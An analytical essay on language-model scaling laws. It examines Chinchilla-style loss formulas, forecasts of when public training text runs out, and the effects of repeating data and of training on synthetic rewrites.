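With the data fixed, the first tenfold increase in compute brings about 80% of the gain it would have brought with more text, and the third brings less than 40%. In the right-hand column, every hundredfold increase in compute requires almost ten times the data. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* cites this slower growth in data needs, about half the rate of compute, as a reason to expect compute to be the tighter limit. This is reassuring only if the supply of data also grows, because even slowly growing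 demand will eventually exhaust a fixed supply.

These calculations rely on the formula's assumption that a shortage of data raises the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption at Meta in *Skaling* and found that increasing model size and data together lowers the loss by more than the formula's separate size and data terms predict. When they used the Chinchilla formula to predict the loss of the largest runs in two sets of experiments, its average errors were 2.5% and 5.2%. On a loss of 1.85, a 2.5% error is about 0.046, larger than the whole data term at 15 trillion tokens on the re-estimate.

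They propose raising the sum of the two terms to a power k, which moves the floor to E + (B/D^β)^k but does not remove it. This cut the 5.2% error to 0.7% but barely changed the other error. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran much smaller experiments, in which models repeatedly read 100 to 400 million tokens, and found that the penalty for scarce data grew with model size. If the same happens at full scale, the left-hand column of the table is too optimistic.

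### Why each gain costs more than the last

Diminishing returns follow from the formula even when data is unlimited. At the best split, moving a little compute from size to data, or back, makes no difference to the loss. This is true when

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

so the model-size term and the data term keep a fixed ratio and shrink together. Combining that condition with C = 6ND gives N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and D proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). Put either one back into its own term, and the reducible loss R becomes

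R = K · C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β)

and K is a constant. The exponent γ is 0.178 on the re-estimated constants and 0.155 on the unrounded originals. Doubling the compute therefore removes only 10 to 12% of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/γ) times the compute, about 49 times on the re-estimate and 88 times on the originals.

The compute required rises much faster for equal absolute cuts in loss than for equal proportional ones. Under the re-estimated formula, Chinchilla's reducible loss was about 0.16. Cutting it by 0.04 would take five times Chinchilla's compute, cutting it by 0.08 would take about 49 times, and cutting it by 0.12 would take about 2,400 times. A fourth cut of 0.04 would bring the reducible loss to zero, which no finite amount of compute could achieve.

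Altman's rule that intelligence equals the logarithm of resources looks more generous than this, but the two can be reconciled. Taking logarithms of the power law gives

log R = log K − γ · log C

so each tenfold increase in compute lowers log R by the same amount. If "intelligence" counts how many times training has halved the reducible loss, Altman's rule is the Chinchilla law in other units. If it means the fall in the loss itself, the rule is too optimistic, because each tenfold increase removes about a third of a smaller and smaller remainder.

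Altman's *Three Observations* supports its promise of predictable gains by citing the accuracy of scaling laws over many orders of magnitude. But the Chinchilla law predicts loss, and the claim that lower loss brings a proportional gain in intelligence needs separate evidence. Altman's "resources" also include data. If compute grows and data doesn't, the predicted loss levels off at a limit set by the amount of data, and even the logarithmic gains Altman describes run out.

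### From loss to skill

People buy models for their capabilities rather than their loss. Loss is averaged over every token, so a very small drop can reflect an improvement that any reader would notice, as in Gwern's pronoun example.

Gopher and Chinchilla show how large the difference can be. On one collection of ordinary web pages, Chinchilla's loss was 0.667 bits per byte against Gopher's 0.691, a reduction of 3.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, with about a fifth fewer mistakes. A panel of 73 experienced forecasters had expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla's loss might be lower partly because its larger training set contained test passages, but they thought this was less of a problem for MMLU.

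This comparison gives a sense of how much a data limit might matter. By the re-estimated formula, Gopher and Chinchilla should differ by only 0.026 in loss. The data term at 15 trillion tokens is larger, at 0.032. Nobody knows whether an equal fall in loss would bring an equal improvement further along the curve, but 0.032 is clearly too large to ignore.

The improvement was also uneven. Chinchilla's score rose from 49.4% to 67.2% in conceptual physics but fell from 37.0% to 32.0% in college mathematics. A change of a few points in a single subject may be chance. Still, a lower average loss did not guarantee improvement in every skill, and AI would need to improve in all of them to match people at everything.

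Averages over many tasks are easier to predict. Epoch AI cites a 2023 study by David Owen, who found that average scores on two broad sets of tasks rose smoothly with scale. He could also account for results on most of the tasks he examined using the loss predicted by scaling laws. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes later work that relates pretraining loss to task performance, even for models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

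Other researchers have reported emergent abilities, which are missing in smaller models and appear suddenly at a certain size. Epoch AI attributes this to some tasks being all or nothing, such as generating a sequence of numbers, where a model either learns the procedure or doesn't. It expects models to improve gradually at most valuable work, because such work combines many skills and people can do it more or less well. That is plausible for writing a report, but less so for a long job in which one mistake spoils the result.

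### Small errors in long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that short tests make progress on such jobs look slower than it is. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the whole task. It will then complete t steps with probability p^t. The number of steps at which it succeeds half the time is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

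With p = 0.99, H is 0.693/0.01005, or about 69 steps. With p = 0.999, it is about 693. The second model can finish tasks ten times as long because its error rate is a tenth of the first model's. On a test of single steps, it would score only 0.9 percentage points higher, and a reader who saw only that result might conclude that progress had almost stopped.

This argument doesn't rule out diminishing returns. If the error rate per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, H would grow as C^0.178, and doubling the task length would take 49 times the compute. Nobody has shown that errors per step follow this curve, and reinforcement learning may reduce them much faster than pretraining alone. Sinha and colleagues have good reason not to treat a flat score on a short test as proof of a plateau, but to show that longer tasks will justify the spending, they would also need to know how much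 each reduction in the error rate costs.

Sinha and colleagues state that the formula makes two assumptions. It assumes that every step has the same chance of success, independent of the others, and that the model never repairs a mistake. They tested the first assumption with a task that required almost no skill. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a whole number to each of a set of common words, then gave it one word per turn and asked it to keep a running total of the numbers.

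All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best of the seven models tested, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. With a constant 99% accuracy on each turn, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models stayed above 50% for more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of scale did not appear to shrink as models grew, though only a few sizes were available.

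To find out why accuracy fell, they edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong totals. Models made more mistakes when the record contained more wrong totals, and increasing their size didn't fix this. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have the problem. In a separate test that gave a model many words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 of them with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If the formula applied, those lengths would correspond to about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points per step would produce a fivefold difference in the length a model could handle.

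The formula can underestimate or overestimate the length of real job an AI system can finish. A system that runs tests, as a programmer does, can find and fix its errors, so it can finish longer jobs than the formula allows. But the steps of a real job differ in difficulty. If one step out of a hundred calls for a judgement that the model gets right 30% of the time, the model will finish the job at most 30% of the time, however reliable it is at the other 99. Steps that depend on a repair technician's unrecorded skills could easily be of this kind. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

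### How far to trust the curve

The Chinchilla law is a curve fitted to a set of experiments, and no theory guarantees that it will hold for the next model. Those experiments used at most 500 billion tokens, so the floor at 15 trillion tokens extends the curve thirtyfold and the floor at 300 trillion extends it six hundredfold. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable models at large scale, and they noticed that their results bent slightly away from a pure power law at high compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original data well, but that its predictions get worse as the compute gap between the fitted runs and the predicted runs grows.

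Even when the formula has the right shape, the data may not determine its constants. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for other curves that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as the curve the usual fitting procedure returns. They then extended these curves to 300 times the largest training compute in each set. Estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves.

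Part of that spread arises because the usual procedure often misses the best fit. Better fitting would not remove all of it, since in an artificial example two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. Such a curve can be useful to a company planning a model ten times larger than its last, but someone using it to estimate the cost of reaching a distant level of AI could be wrong by a factor of 100 without making a mistake.

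The formula also leaves out much of what developers can change. D counts tokens regardless of their content, although Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that larger datasets would help only if they were of high quality. The formula covers only pretraining, so it doesn't estimate what reinforcement learning adds. E is the unpredictability of text, not a level of human ability, and no point on the curve marks where a model would match a doctor or an engineer.

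The constants also depend on the training method. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to models that learn by filling in masked words instead of predicting the next one. Their exponents are similar, but the best split uses 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than Chinchilla's. A better method could reduce the compute needed for progress, most of all if it raised the exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that both of theirs were below 0.5 and urged later researchers to raise them. If a new method brought both up to 0.5, halving the reducible loss would take 16 times the compute instead of 49.

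## When does the supply of public text run out?

Under the Chinchilla law, every tenfold increase in compute requires about three times as much text. If compute keeps growing and the supply of text barely does, a training run will eventually need more text than there is. The best-known forecast of when this will happen is by Villalobos and colleagues, who revised their 2022 work in 2024. They estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of publicly available text written by people, after allowing for quality and repetition, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the trends of that time continued, they expected a developer to train a model on all of this text in about 2028, with an 80% chance that this would happen between 2026 and 2032.

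### Counting the web by searching for words

Villalobos and colleagues first estimated the size of Google's index. They measured how often different words occur in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for the same words. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in RefinedWeb and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should contain about 250 billion pages. Using 100 words, from very common to rare, they got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Their estimate of 510 trillion tokens for the index is equivalent to about 2,000 tokens per page.

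The figure of 300 trillion tokens reflects two adjustments to the raw count. The first removed text too poor to be worth training on. The second multiplied the remainder by two to five, because a model can read the same text several times before the benefit fades. The figure therefore corresponds to only about 60 to 150 trillion tokens of different text, or 12% to 29% of the index. A developer who reached 300 trillion would already be training its model on the same pages several times.

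The count of pages could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It may be too high, because Google's ordinary search page shows about half as many results for a word as the programming interface that Villalobos and colleagues used. But the share of pages in English is more than twice as high in Common Crawl as in OBDILCI's estimate for the whole web. If OBDILCI is right and the word counts came from an unrepresentative sample, the true total could be up to 2.25 times larger.

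The stock of public text grows slowly. A December 2024 Nature feature on the forecast reported that usable text was growing by less than 10% a year, while training sets were more than doubling. To project the supply, Villalobos and colleagues multiplied the world's population by the share of people online and assumed that each user keeps writing the same amount. A model of this type fitted the number of posts on Reddit, whose growth has slowed over time. They also found that the size of Google's index had fluctuated around a stable average for a decade, although more people were going online every year. This may be partly because old pages disappear, since most studies find that between 2% and 16% of links break in a year. Google may also be limiting the size of its index to save money.

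### Why the first forecast was too early

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) gave a much earlier date, forecasting that developers would exhaust high-quality text in about 2024, with a 90% interval from mid-2023 to late 2025. It forecast that lower-quality text would last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

To decide what counted as high quality, they looked at three training sets that developers had already used. About half of each came from web pages, and most of the rest was books, scientific papers, code and news. They estimated how much text there was in digitised books, papers and public code, and assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of any good training set. The supply of these sources therefore limited the total amount of high-quality text, which they estimated at about 9 trillion words.

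Later research undermined this in two ways. Researchers found that carefully filtered web text could produce better models than hand-picked collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold. They also found that models could read a dataset several times with little loss, which multiplied it by a further two to five. By 2024, Llama 3's training set alone held about 12 trillion words, more than the central estimate in 2022 for all the good text in the world.

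The 2022 forecast failed mainly because the team misjudged which text was usable. The same mistake could happen again, with either too much or too little text counted as usable. Even in 2022, the team did not think AI progress would end in 2024, and they gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. That estimate came from a poll of some Epoch staff, so it is informed opinion and deserves less weight than the count of web pages.

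### Working out the date by hand

For the 2024 forecast, Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections of demand with equal weight. One assumed that training sets would keep growing at their past rate of about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, a developer starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 would reach 300 trillion, a 20-fold increase, in 3.4 years, or by the autumn of 2027.

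The other projection started from compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are the right amount for a model with

300 trillion / 20 = 15 trillion parameters

and the training compute, using C = 6ND, is

6 × (1.5 × 10¹³) × (3 × 10¹⁴) = 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP

The largest training run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The run that uses all the text would be 54 times larger. Epoch estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a 54-fold increase takes

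log 54 / log 5 ≈ 2.5 years

The supply runs out around the end of 2027, counting from Grok 4's release in mid-2025. The wait ranges from 2.2 to 2.9 years across Epoch's 90% interval for the growth rate, which is four to six times a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimated a slightly larger final run, about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because they expected the stock to have grown to around 400 trillion tokens by 2028.

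The date is not very sensitive to the size of the stock, because compute grows with the square of the number of tokens. The crossing comes a little over one year after Grok 4 if there are 100 trillion usable tokens, and four years after it if there are 1,000 trillion. A tenfold difference in the stock therefore moves the date by less than three years, and correcting for the possible error over languages would add only one year.

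### Smaller models, more reinforcement learning

This calculation depends on developers training on 20 tokens per parameter, but many use far more to get a model that is cheaper to run. Researchers call this deliberate choice overtraining. A model overtrained by a factor of five is trained on 100 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 214 tokens per parameter, so it was overtrained by a factor of roughly ten.

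Overtraining uses up text sooner because a smaller model processes more tokens with the same compute. The table shows the same calculation for a stock of 300 trillion tokens.

| Overtraining | Parameters | Compute at which the text runs out | Years after Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2.5 |
| 5 times | 3 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 1.5 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.0 |
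| 100 times | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Already within reach |

Villalobos and colleagues considered overtraining by a factor of five reasonable for their projection, which brought the median date for running out of text forward to 2027. In a simple model of profit-maximising companies, they found that anything from almost no overtraining to a factor of 100 could make sense, depending on how customers respond to price and quality. At a factor of 100, the stock would have run out in 2025. The largest models are usually overtrained less than small ones, because training a very large model on that much extra text is expensive.

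Reinforcement learning delays the point when public text runs out. Training a model on mathematics problems in this way uses compute but no more web text. If developers spent half of their training compute on reinforcement learning, total compute would have to be twice as large before pretraining used all the text. That would delay the date by about five months if compute grew fivefold each year. If they spent 90% on it, the delay would be about 17 months.

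The delay is longer if pretraining compute stops growing for a while, and something like this happened with GPT-5 in 2025. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, GPT-5's pretraining would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP if OpenAI's earlier trend had continued. Epoch estimates that it used less compute than its predecessor's. One model doesn't establish a trend, and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, insisted that "pre-training isn't dead". But a company that skips one large increase in pretraining compute also skips the increase in text that would have gone with it.

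The supply of chips might cause a further delay. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Developers can grow their largest runs faster than this for a while by training for longer or using a bigger share of their chips. If those runs grew only as fast as chip sales, the calculation without overtraining would give a date in late 2029.

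### Has it already happened?

Some people who work on AI think public text has already run out. In September 2026 Yang Hongxia, a professor of generative AI at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, told a finance conference in Guangzhou that scaling laws still work. People have stopped talking about them, she said, because no publicly crawlable internet data is left, according to 凤凰网's *杨红霞：为什么“AI大力出奇迹”失效？* (2026). The report includes no measurement to support this. Yang also founded InfiX.ai and used the speech to promote model fusion, which merges thousands of specialised models trained on local data into one. A shortage of public data would make that approach more attractive.

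willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, an essay calling for a huge data-collection project, is a little less pessimistic. He writes that developers are "soon to hit the limits of public data for pretraining", and that reinforcement learning has given them a reprieve. He also puts the stock at 300 trillion tokens. This matches Epoch's estimate, so it probably isn't independent evidence. Both he and Yang are making a more specific claim than Sutskever's remark that there is only one internet, which says that data is limited but not how much remains.

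Researchers also disagreed in 2024. Shayne Longpre, who leads the Data Provenance Initiative, told Nature that he strongly suspected the shortage was already being felt. Villalobos told the magazine that he didn't think anyone at the large AI companies was panicking.

The training sets that developers have disclosed are much smaller than the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens. Llama 4 Behemoth's has 30 trillion tokens, or 10% of the stock, and Inkling's has 45 trillion, or 15%, though not all of Inkling's are text. But the estimate is based on 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text, and 45 trillion is 30% to 75% of that. A developer that doesn't want to repeat its data may be quite close to the limit.

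Disclosed training sets have also fallen behind the trend. If the largest set had grown 2.4 times a year since Llama 3, it would have reached about 86 trillion tokens by April 2026. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the investment firm BOND, puts the historical rate higher, at 250% a year, or 3.5 times, based on Epoch's data up to May 2025. At that rate, the largest set would have reached about 184 trillion tokens by then, four times as many as Inkling's.

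Either training sets are growing more slowly, or the largest ones are secret. Villalobos and colleagues left GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their historical data because OpenAI and Google had not reported how much text those models were trained on. When OpenAI released o1, its first model to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, it did not disclose the size of the model or its training set.

Training compute gives only a rough estimate of how many tokens an undisclosed training set contains. From an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Villalobos and colleagues inferred that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra each used around 13 trillion tokens. The same method gives about 41 trillion for Grok 4 if xAI trained it at 20 tokens per parameter, and about 129 trillion at 200 tokens per parameter. Both Grok 4 figures assume that xAI spent all the compute on pretraining, so any spent on reinforcement learning would lower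 them. Grok 4 may therefore have used the equivalent of a seventh of the stock of public text or nearly half of it, though some of its tokens may not have been public text written by people.

Yang's claim could still be right in a narrower sense. A large company may have already downloaded almost every useful page that its crawlers can reach, especially now that so many sites block them, but trained models on only part of that text. If she meant that developers have already trained models on all the usable public text, no published figure supports her, though outsiders can't rule it out.

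### After the crossing point

After a developer has used all the public text, training can continue, but that supply can grow only as fast as people add to it. At 10% a year, the upper limit of Nature's figure, the stock takes more than seven years to double, while training sets growing 2.4-fold a year double in less than ten months.

Under the Chinchilla formula with the re-estimated constants, the data term (the part of the loss caused by limited training text) falls by 27% a year if training data grows by a factor of 2.4 a year. If the data grows by 10% a year, the term falls by only 3.4%. A developer that kept to 20 tokens per parameter could then increase its compute by only 21% a year, because model size and data would each grow by 10%.

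A developer with more compute than that would probably train larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with the data fixed at 300 trillion tokens, this would improve models by at most as much as a hundredfold increase in compute with unlimited text. Obtaining that improvement would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. They expected progress to continue at a falling rate for another three to six years and then plateau, which would be between 2031 and 2034 if counted from 2028. The larger models would also be slower and more expensive to use.

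The formula predicts this if nobody finds another source of data or a way to learn more from the same text. Pretraining on public text could then still bring some gains, but not at the present pace. Villalobos and colleagues think such a plateau is unlikely. They expect that as data becomes scarce, companies will put much more money into synthetic data, other kinds of recordings and methods that need less text, and that some of these efforts will succeed.

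## Can old text be reused, or new text be generated?

The cheapest way to get more out of a fixed supply of text is to train on it again. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already assumes some repetition. How much more repetition is useful depends on how quickly text loses its value each time a model trains on it.

### What a repeated page is worth

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 passes over the same text. They assumed that each pass is worth less than the one before by a constant fraction, δ. If a model reads U tokens once and then repeats them R times, the total is worth

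D' = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R · U

tokens of fresh text. When δ is small, this sum is close to

D' = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)), where R* = (1 − δ)/δ

D' then replaces the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula. The best fit put R* at 15.39, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the last.

With four passes, R is 3, because the first pass isn't a repeat. The exponential e^(−3/15.39) is 0.823, so

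D'/U = 1 + 15.39 × (1 − 0.823) = 3.7

and four passes are worth 3.7 sets of fresh text. As R grows without limit the exponential goes to zero, and D'/U can never exceed 1 + 15.39, or about 16.4.

| Passes | Total worth, in sets of fresh text | Worth of the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.08 |
| Without limit | 16.4 | 0 |

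A direct test supports the top half of the table. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained on four passes through the same 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5% higher than an identical model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. The loss was about 2.2, so the difference was 0.011, less than half the gap that the re-estimated Chinchilla formula predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla.

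The formula overestimates the benefit of heavy repetition because it doesn't account for the harm an extra pass can do. In the experiments, some models trained for 44 passes over the same text got worse partway through, and Muennighoff and colleagues removed such outliers before fitting the constants. They estimated that worthwhile gains end at around 16 passes.

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" also fits a similar formula to model size, and finds that extra parameters lose their value about three times as fast as extra passes over the text. A developer with spare compute and no new text should therefore use more of that compute for repeated passes than for a larger model. In a test with 25 billion tokens of text, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla rule recommends, trained for longer with the same compute, reached a lower loss than a model of the recommended size.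 Mixing in Python code roughly doubled the useful supply of text, even for tasks in ordinary language, but developers of large models already train on code.

### Keeping a model from memorising

A model that reads the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting text it hasn't seen. Engineers call this overfitting, and they call the methods that reduce it regularisation. The most common method is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step of training. A parameter then stays large only if the training data keeps pushing it away from zero.

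The constant R* describes models trained with an ordinary amount of weight decay. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the best amount for repeated text is 30 times larger than usual. With that setting, loss fell steadily as models grew, instead of turning upwards. Averaging the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text further lowered the limit that loss approached. Running several models takes a lot of compute, but a single model an eighth of their combined size, trained to imitate them, kept 83% of the benefit. On a collection of mathematical text, the techniques needed 17.5 times less data than ordinary continued training. That result concerns a specialised late stage of training, so the same saving can't be assumed for the whole web.

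In a small-scale experiment, Xu and colleagues had a model with 257 million parameters read the same 100 million tokens repeatedly. Heavier weight decay cut its loss from 3.88 to 3.42. They then hid random words in a second copy of each passage and trained the model on both copies, which made it harder for the model to rely on memorised strings of words. Across models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this improved results further, by about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text would, but each step took more computation. The larger models gained most.

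Diffusion language models, which learn by filling in blanks, have something like this built in. The training program blanks out different words on each pass, so the model gets a different exercise from the same page every time. Based on more than 20,000 training runs, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* predicts that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could train on the same trillion tokens about 1,100 times before it started to get worse. That doesn't mean it would learn 1,100 times as much from the text, and the fitted formula tends to overshoot the best number of passes. Training this way also takes a lot of compute. For 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives an optimum of almost 3,000 passes, which would use about three times the estimated training compute of Grok 4 for a model with only 8.7 billion parameters.

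Much of diffusion's advantage may come from comparing it with badly regularised models. In Xu and colleagues' test with ordinary weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.60, against 3.88 for the model that predicted the next word. Heavy weight decay lowered the losses to 3.48 and 3.42 respectively. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on that model's true loss, so the two models are then about level. Still, these results suggest that the limit of 16.4 depends more on the training recipe used in 2023 than on text itself.

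### Duplicates that nobody chose

Developers can decide how often to repeat a whole dataset, but a dataset also contains repeats that slipped past the filters. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much these repeats harm models. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on text that was 90% fresh and 10% repeated documents from a small pool. They kept the 10% share constant and varied only the size of the pool, so a smaller pool meant more repeats of each document.

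Repeating a pool of intermediate size did more damage than repeating a tiny pool thousands of times or a large pool a few times. This is probably because a tiny pool takes little capacity to memorise and a large one is almost as good as fresh text, while an intermediate pool can be memorised but takes a lot of capacity. The largest model did worst at roughly 100 to 150 repeats, where it reached a loss that a model trained without repeats would have reached with 67% of the compute. A third of its compute was therefore wasted, compared with 19% for the smallest model. These percentages are imprecise because they depend on a curve through only six training runs, but the pattern appeared at every model size.

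This result is consistent with the finding that four passes over the data do almost no harm, because a model trained on everything four times has no small subset that it can gain from memorising at the expense of the rest. It does mean that a developer who plans to train on web text more than once should remove the existing duplicates first.

Exact copies are fairly easy to find, but documents can also say the same thing in different words, as a text and its translation do. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of duplication in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*. They calculated how each of 1,000 documents would change a model's parameters. An English text and its French translation pushed the parameters in similar directions in stronger models, but in different directions in weak models, which responded mainly to surface wording. A model that recognises that two pages make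 the same point therefore learns less from the second.

They summarise this in a formula. Suppose a model reads n documents that express K different meanings, all equally common. The documents then provide as much independent training signal as

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

documents would if all their meanings were different. Here ρ is between 0 and 1, and measures how far the meaning of a document, and not its wording, determines what the model learns from it. However large n becomes, the result stays below about K/ρ. If ρ rose from 0.1 to 0.5 as models improved, the limit would fall from 10K to 2K without anyone having changed the text.

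Larger collections also contain more near-matches than one would expect from small samples. Kazdan and colleagues took samples of up to 100 million documents from a web collection and used an automatic measure of how similar the documents were in meaning. As the samples grew, the similarity between each document and its closest neighbour rose slowly and predictably at first, then much faster. In a collection written entirely by a model, the faster rise began at about a tenth of the sample size.

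The training experiments by Kazdan and colleagues are weaker evidence. Their models had at most 344 million parameters, too few to recognise a paraphrase reliably, so they had to use exact copies in place of documents with the same meaning, which they call a worst case. Limiting the pool of text did almost no harm to the smallest models but increasing harm to larger ones. Someone who tested a method of stretching data only on small models could therefore easily be too optimistic about it.

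### Model collapse

A language model can write any amount of new text, but training on that text can cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy over successive generations of models. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues showed that models degenerate quickly when each one learns from the output of the one before. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) attributes the collapse to rare knowledge disappearing from synthetic text.

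Rare knowledge can disappear when models are trained on text written by earlier models. Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and that a model learns this frequency perfectly. It then writes 1,000 documents, and the next model is trained only on these. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. If that happens, no later model can learn about the disease. If each new model is trained the same way, the chance that the disease has vanished from the text reaches about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. Real models make this worse, because they make mistakes and tend to favour common phrases over unusual ones.

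Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that models don't collapse in this way if developers add synthetic text to the real text instead of replacing it. In the example, the original document about the disease stays in the collection, so every new model has another chance to learn from it.

The reply seems right for developers who have archives of human writing and no reason to delete them. But new web pages are still a practical difficulty, because models now write some of them and nobody labels which ones. The reply also doesn't show that synthetic text adds anything. Keeping an original document about a disease preserves what people knew about it, but paraphrasing the document a thousand times adds no new cases.

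### Rewriting the web

Most developers who train on synthetic text therefore have a model rewrite real documents rather than write from scratch. Rewriting can rescue text that quality filters reject. For RePro, Yu and Xiong started with 72 billion tokens of web text, of which an automatic filter accepted only 7.2 billion. They had a model with 1 billion parameters rewrite the whole collection, then used the filter to select the best 7.2 billion tokens of the rewrites. The new training set was half original text and half rewritten text.

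A model that rewrites a page may leave facts out or invent new ones, so Yu and Xiong first trained theirs by reinforcement learning. They rewarded it when another model judged the new version better written, and separately for keeping the meaning, the layout and the approximate length. By an automatic count, the rewrites preserved 95% of the key points.

Adding the rewrites improved the average score on 22 tests by 14.5% for a model with 400 million parameters, but by only 4.1% at 1.4 billion and 3.7% at 2.8 billion. Training the largest model for longer raised its gain to 4.7%. Yu and Xiong estimate that recycling multiplies the effective supply of high-quality text by two to three. Part of that increase is new information, because rejected pages can contain facts that accepted pages don't. Rejected pages are also plentiful, since most of the text in Google's index was too poor to count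 towards Villalobos and colleagues' estimate.

Rewriting can also get more out of good text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) describes SynPro, a method that alternates between training a model and writing text for it. A generator rephrases each document and converts it into other forms, such as a question and answer. When the model stops improving, the pipeline updates the generator, using rewards for good writing, accuracy, and teaching the model something it hasn't yet learned. The generator then writes a new batch of text, which is added to the earlier ones, and training continues.

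Yu and Xiong trained each model on a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends for its size. They then converted each model's average score on nine multiple-choice tests into the amount of fresh text, used once, that would produce the same score.

| Model size | Available text | Repetition was worth | SynPro was worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.8 billion tokens | 6.6 billion (8 times) | 34.1 billion (43 times) |
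| 1.1 billion parameters | 2.2 billion tokens | 15.5 billion (7 times) | 57.4 billion (26 times) |
| 2 billion parameters | 4 billion tokens | 21.8 billion (5 times) | 73.9 billion (18 times) |

SynPro was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as repetition, and 8.6 times as much for the smallest model when it had slightly more starting text. But both methods stretched the text less far as the models grew, as one would expect if Kazdan and colleagues are right. Each run continued until the model stopped improving. With SynPro, that took 60 times the starting number of tokens for the smallest model but only about 17 times for the largest.

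The tests may also overstate SynPro's benefit. At 2 billion parameters, its model scored 47% on a test of common-sense questions, against 42% for a model trained on fresh text. But it scored lower on HellaSwag, where models pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, with 54% against 56%. Training on questions and answers may be teaching the model how to take a test as well as what the documents say. Also, none of Yu and Xiong's four baselines is built around the very heavy weight decay that helps so much with repeated text.

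One of Yu and Xiong's results supports Gerstgrasser and colleagues' reply. In a model with 400 million parameters, SynPro normally closed 79% of the gap in scores between training on repeated text and training on fresh text. It closed 57% when they discarded the earlier synthetic batches and trained only on the latest one.

### A scaling law for rewritten text

Counting equivalent tokens leaves out the compute spent on writing them. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include this cost. Their law is

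L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(s) + F

The first two terms are from the Chinchilla formula, and s is the share of training tokens that are rewrites. E is no longer a constant, because rewritten text differs from the natural text used to measure the loss. F is a penalty for repeating natural text, and is zero until the model has trained on all of it once.

The total compute is

C = 6ND + 4·W·s·D

where W is the number of parameters in the rewriter. Reading the original takes two operations per parameter per token, and writing the new version takes another two. If the rewriter is as large as the model in training, each rewritten token costs ten operations per parameter instead of six, or two thirds more than a natural one.

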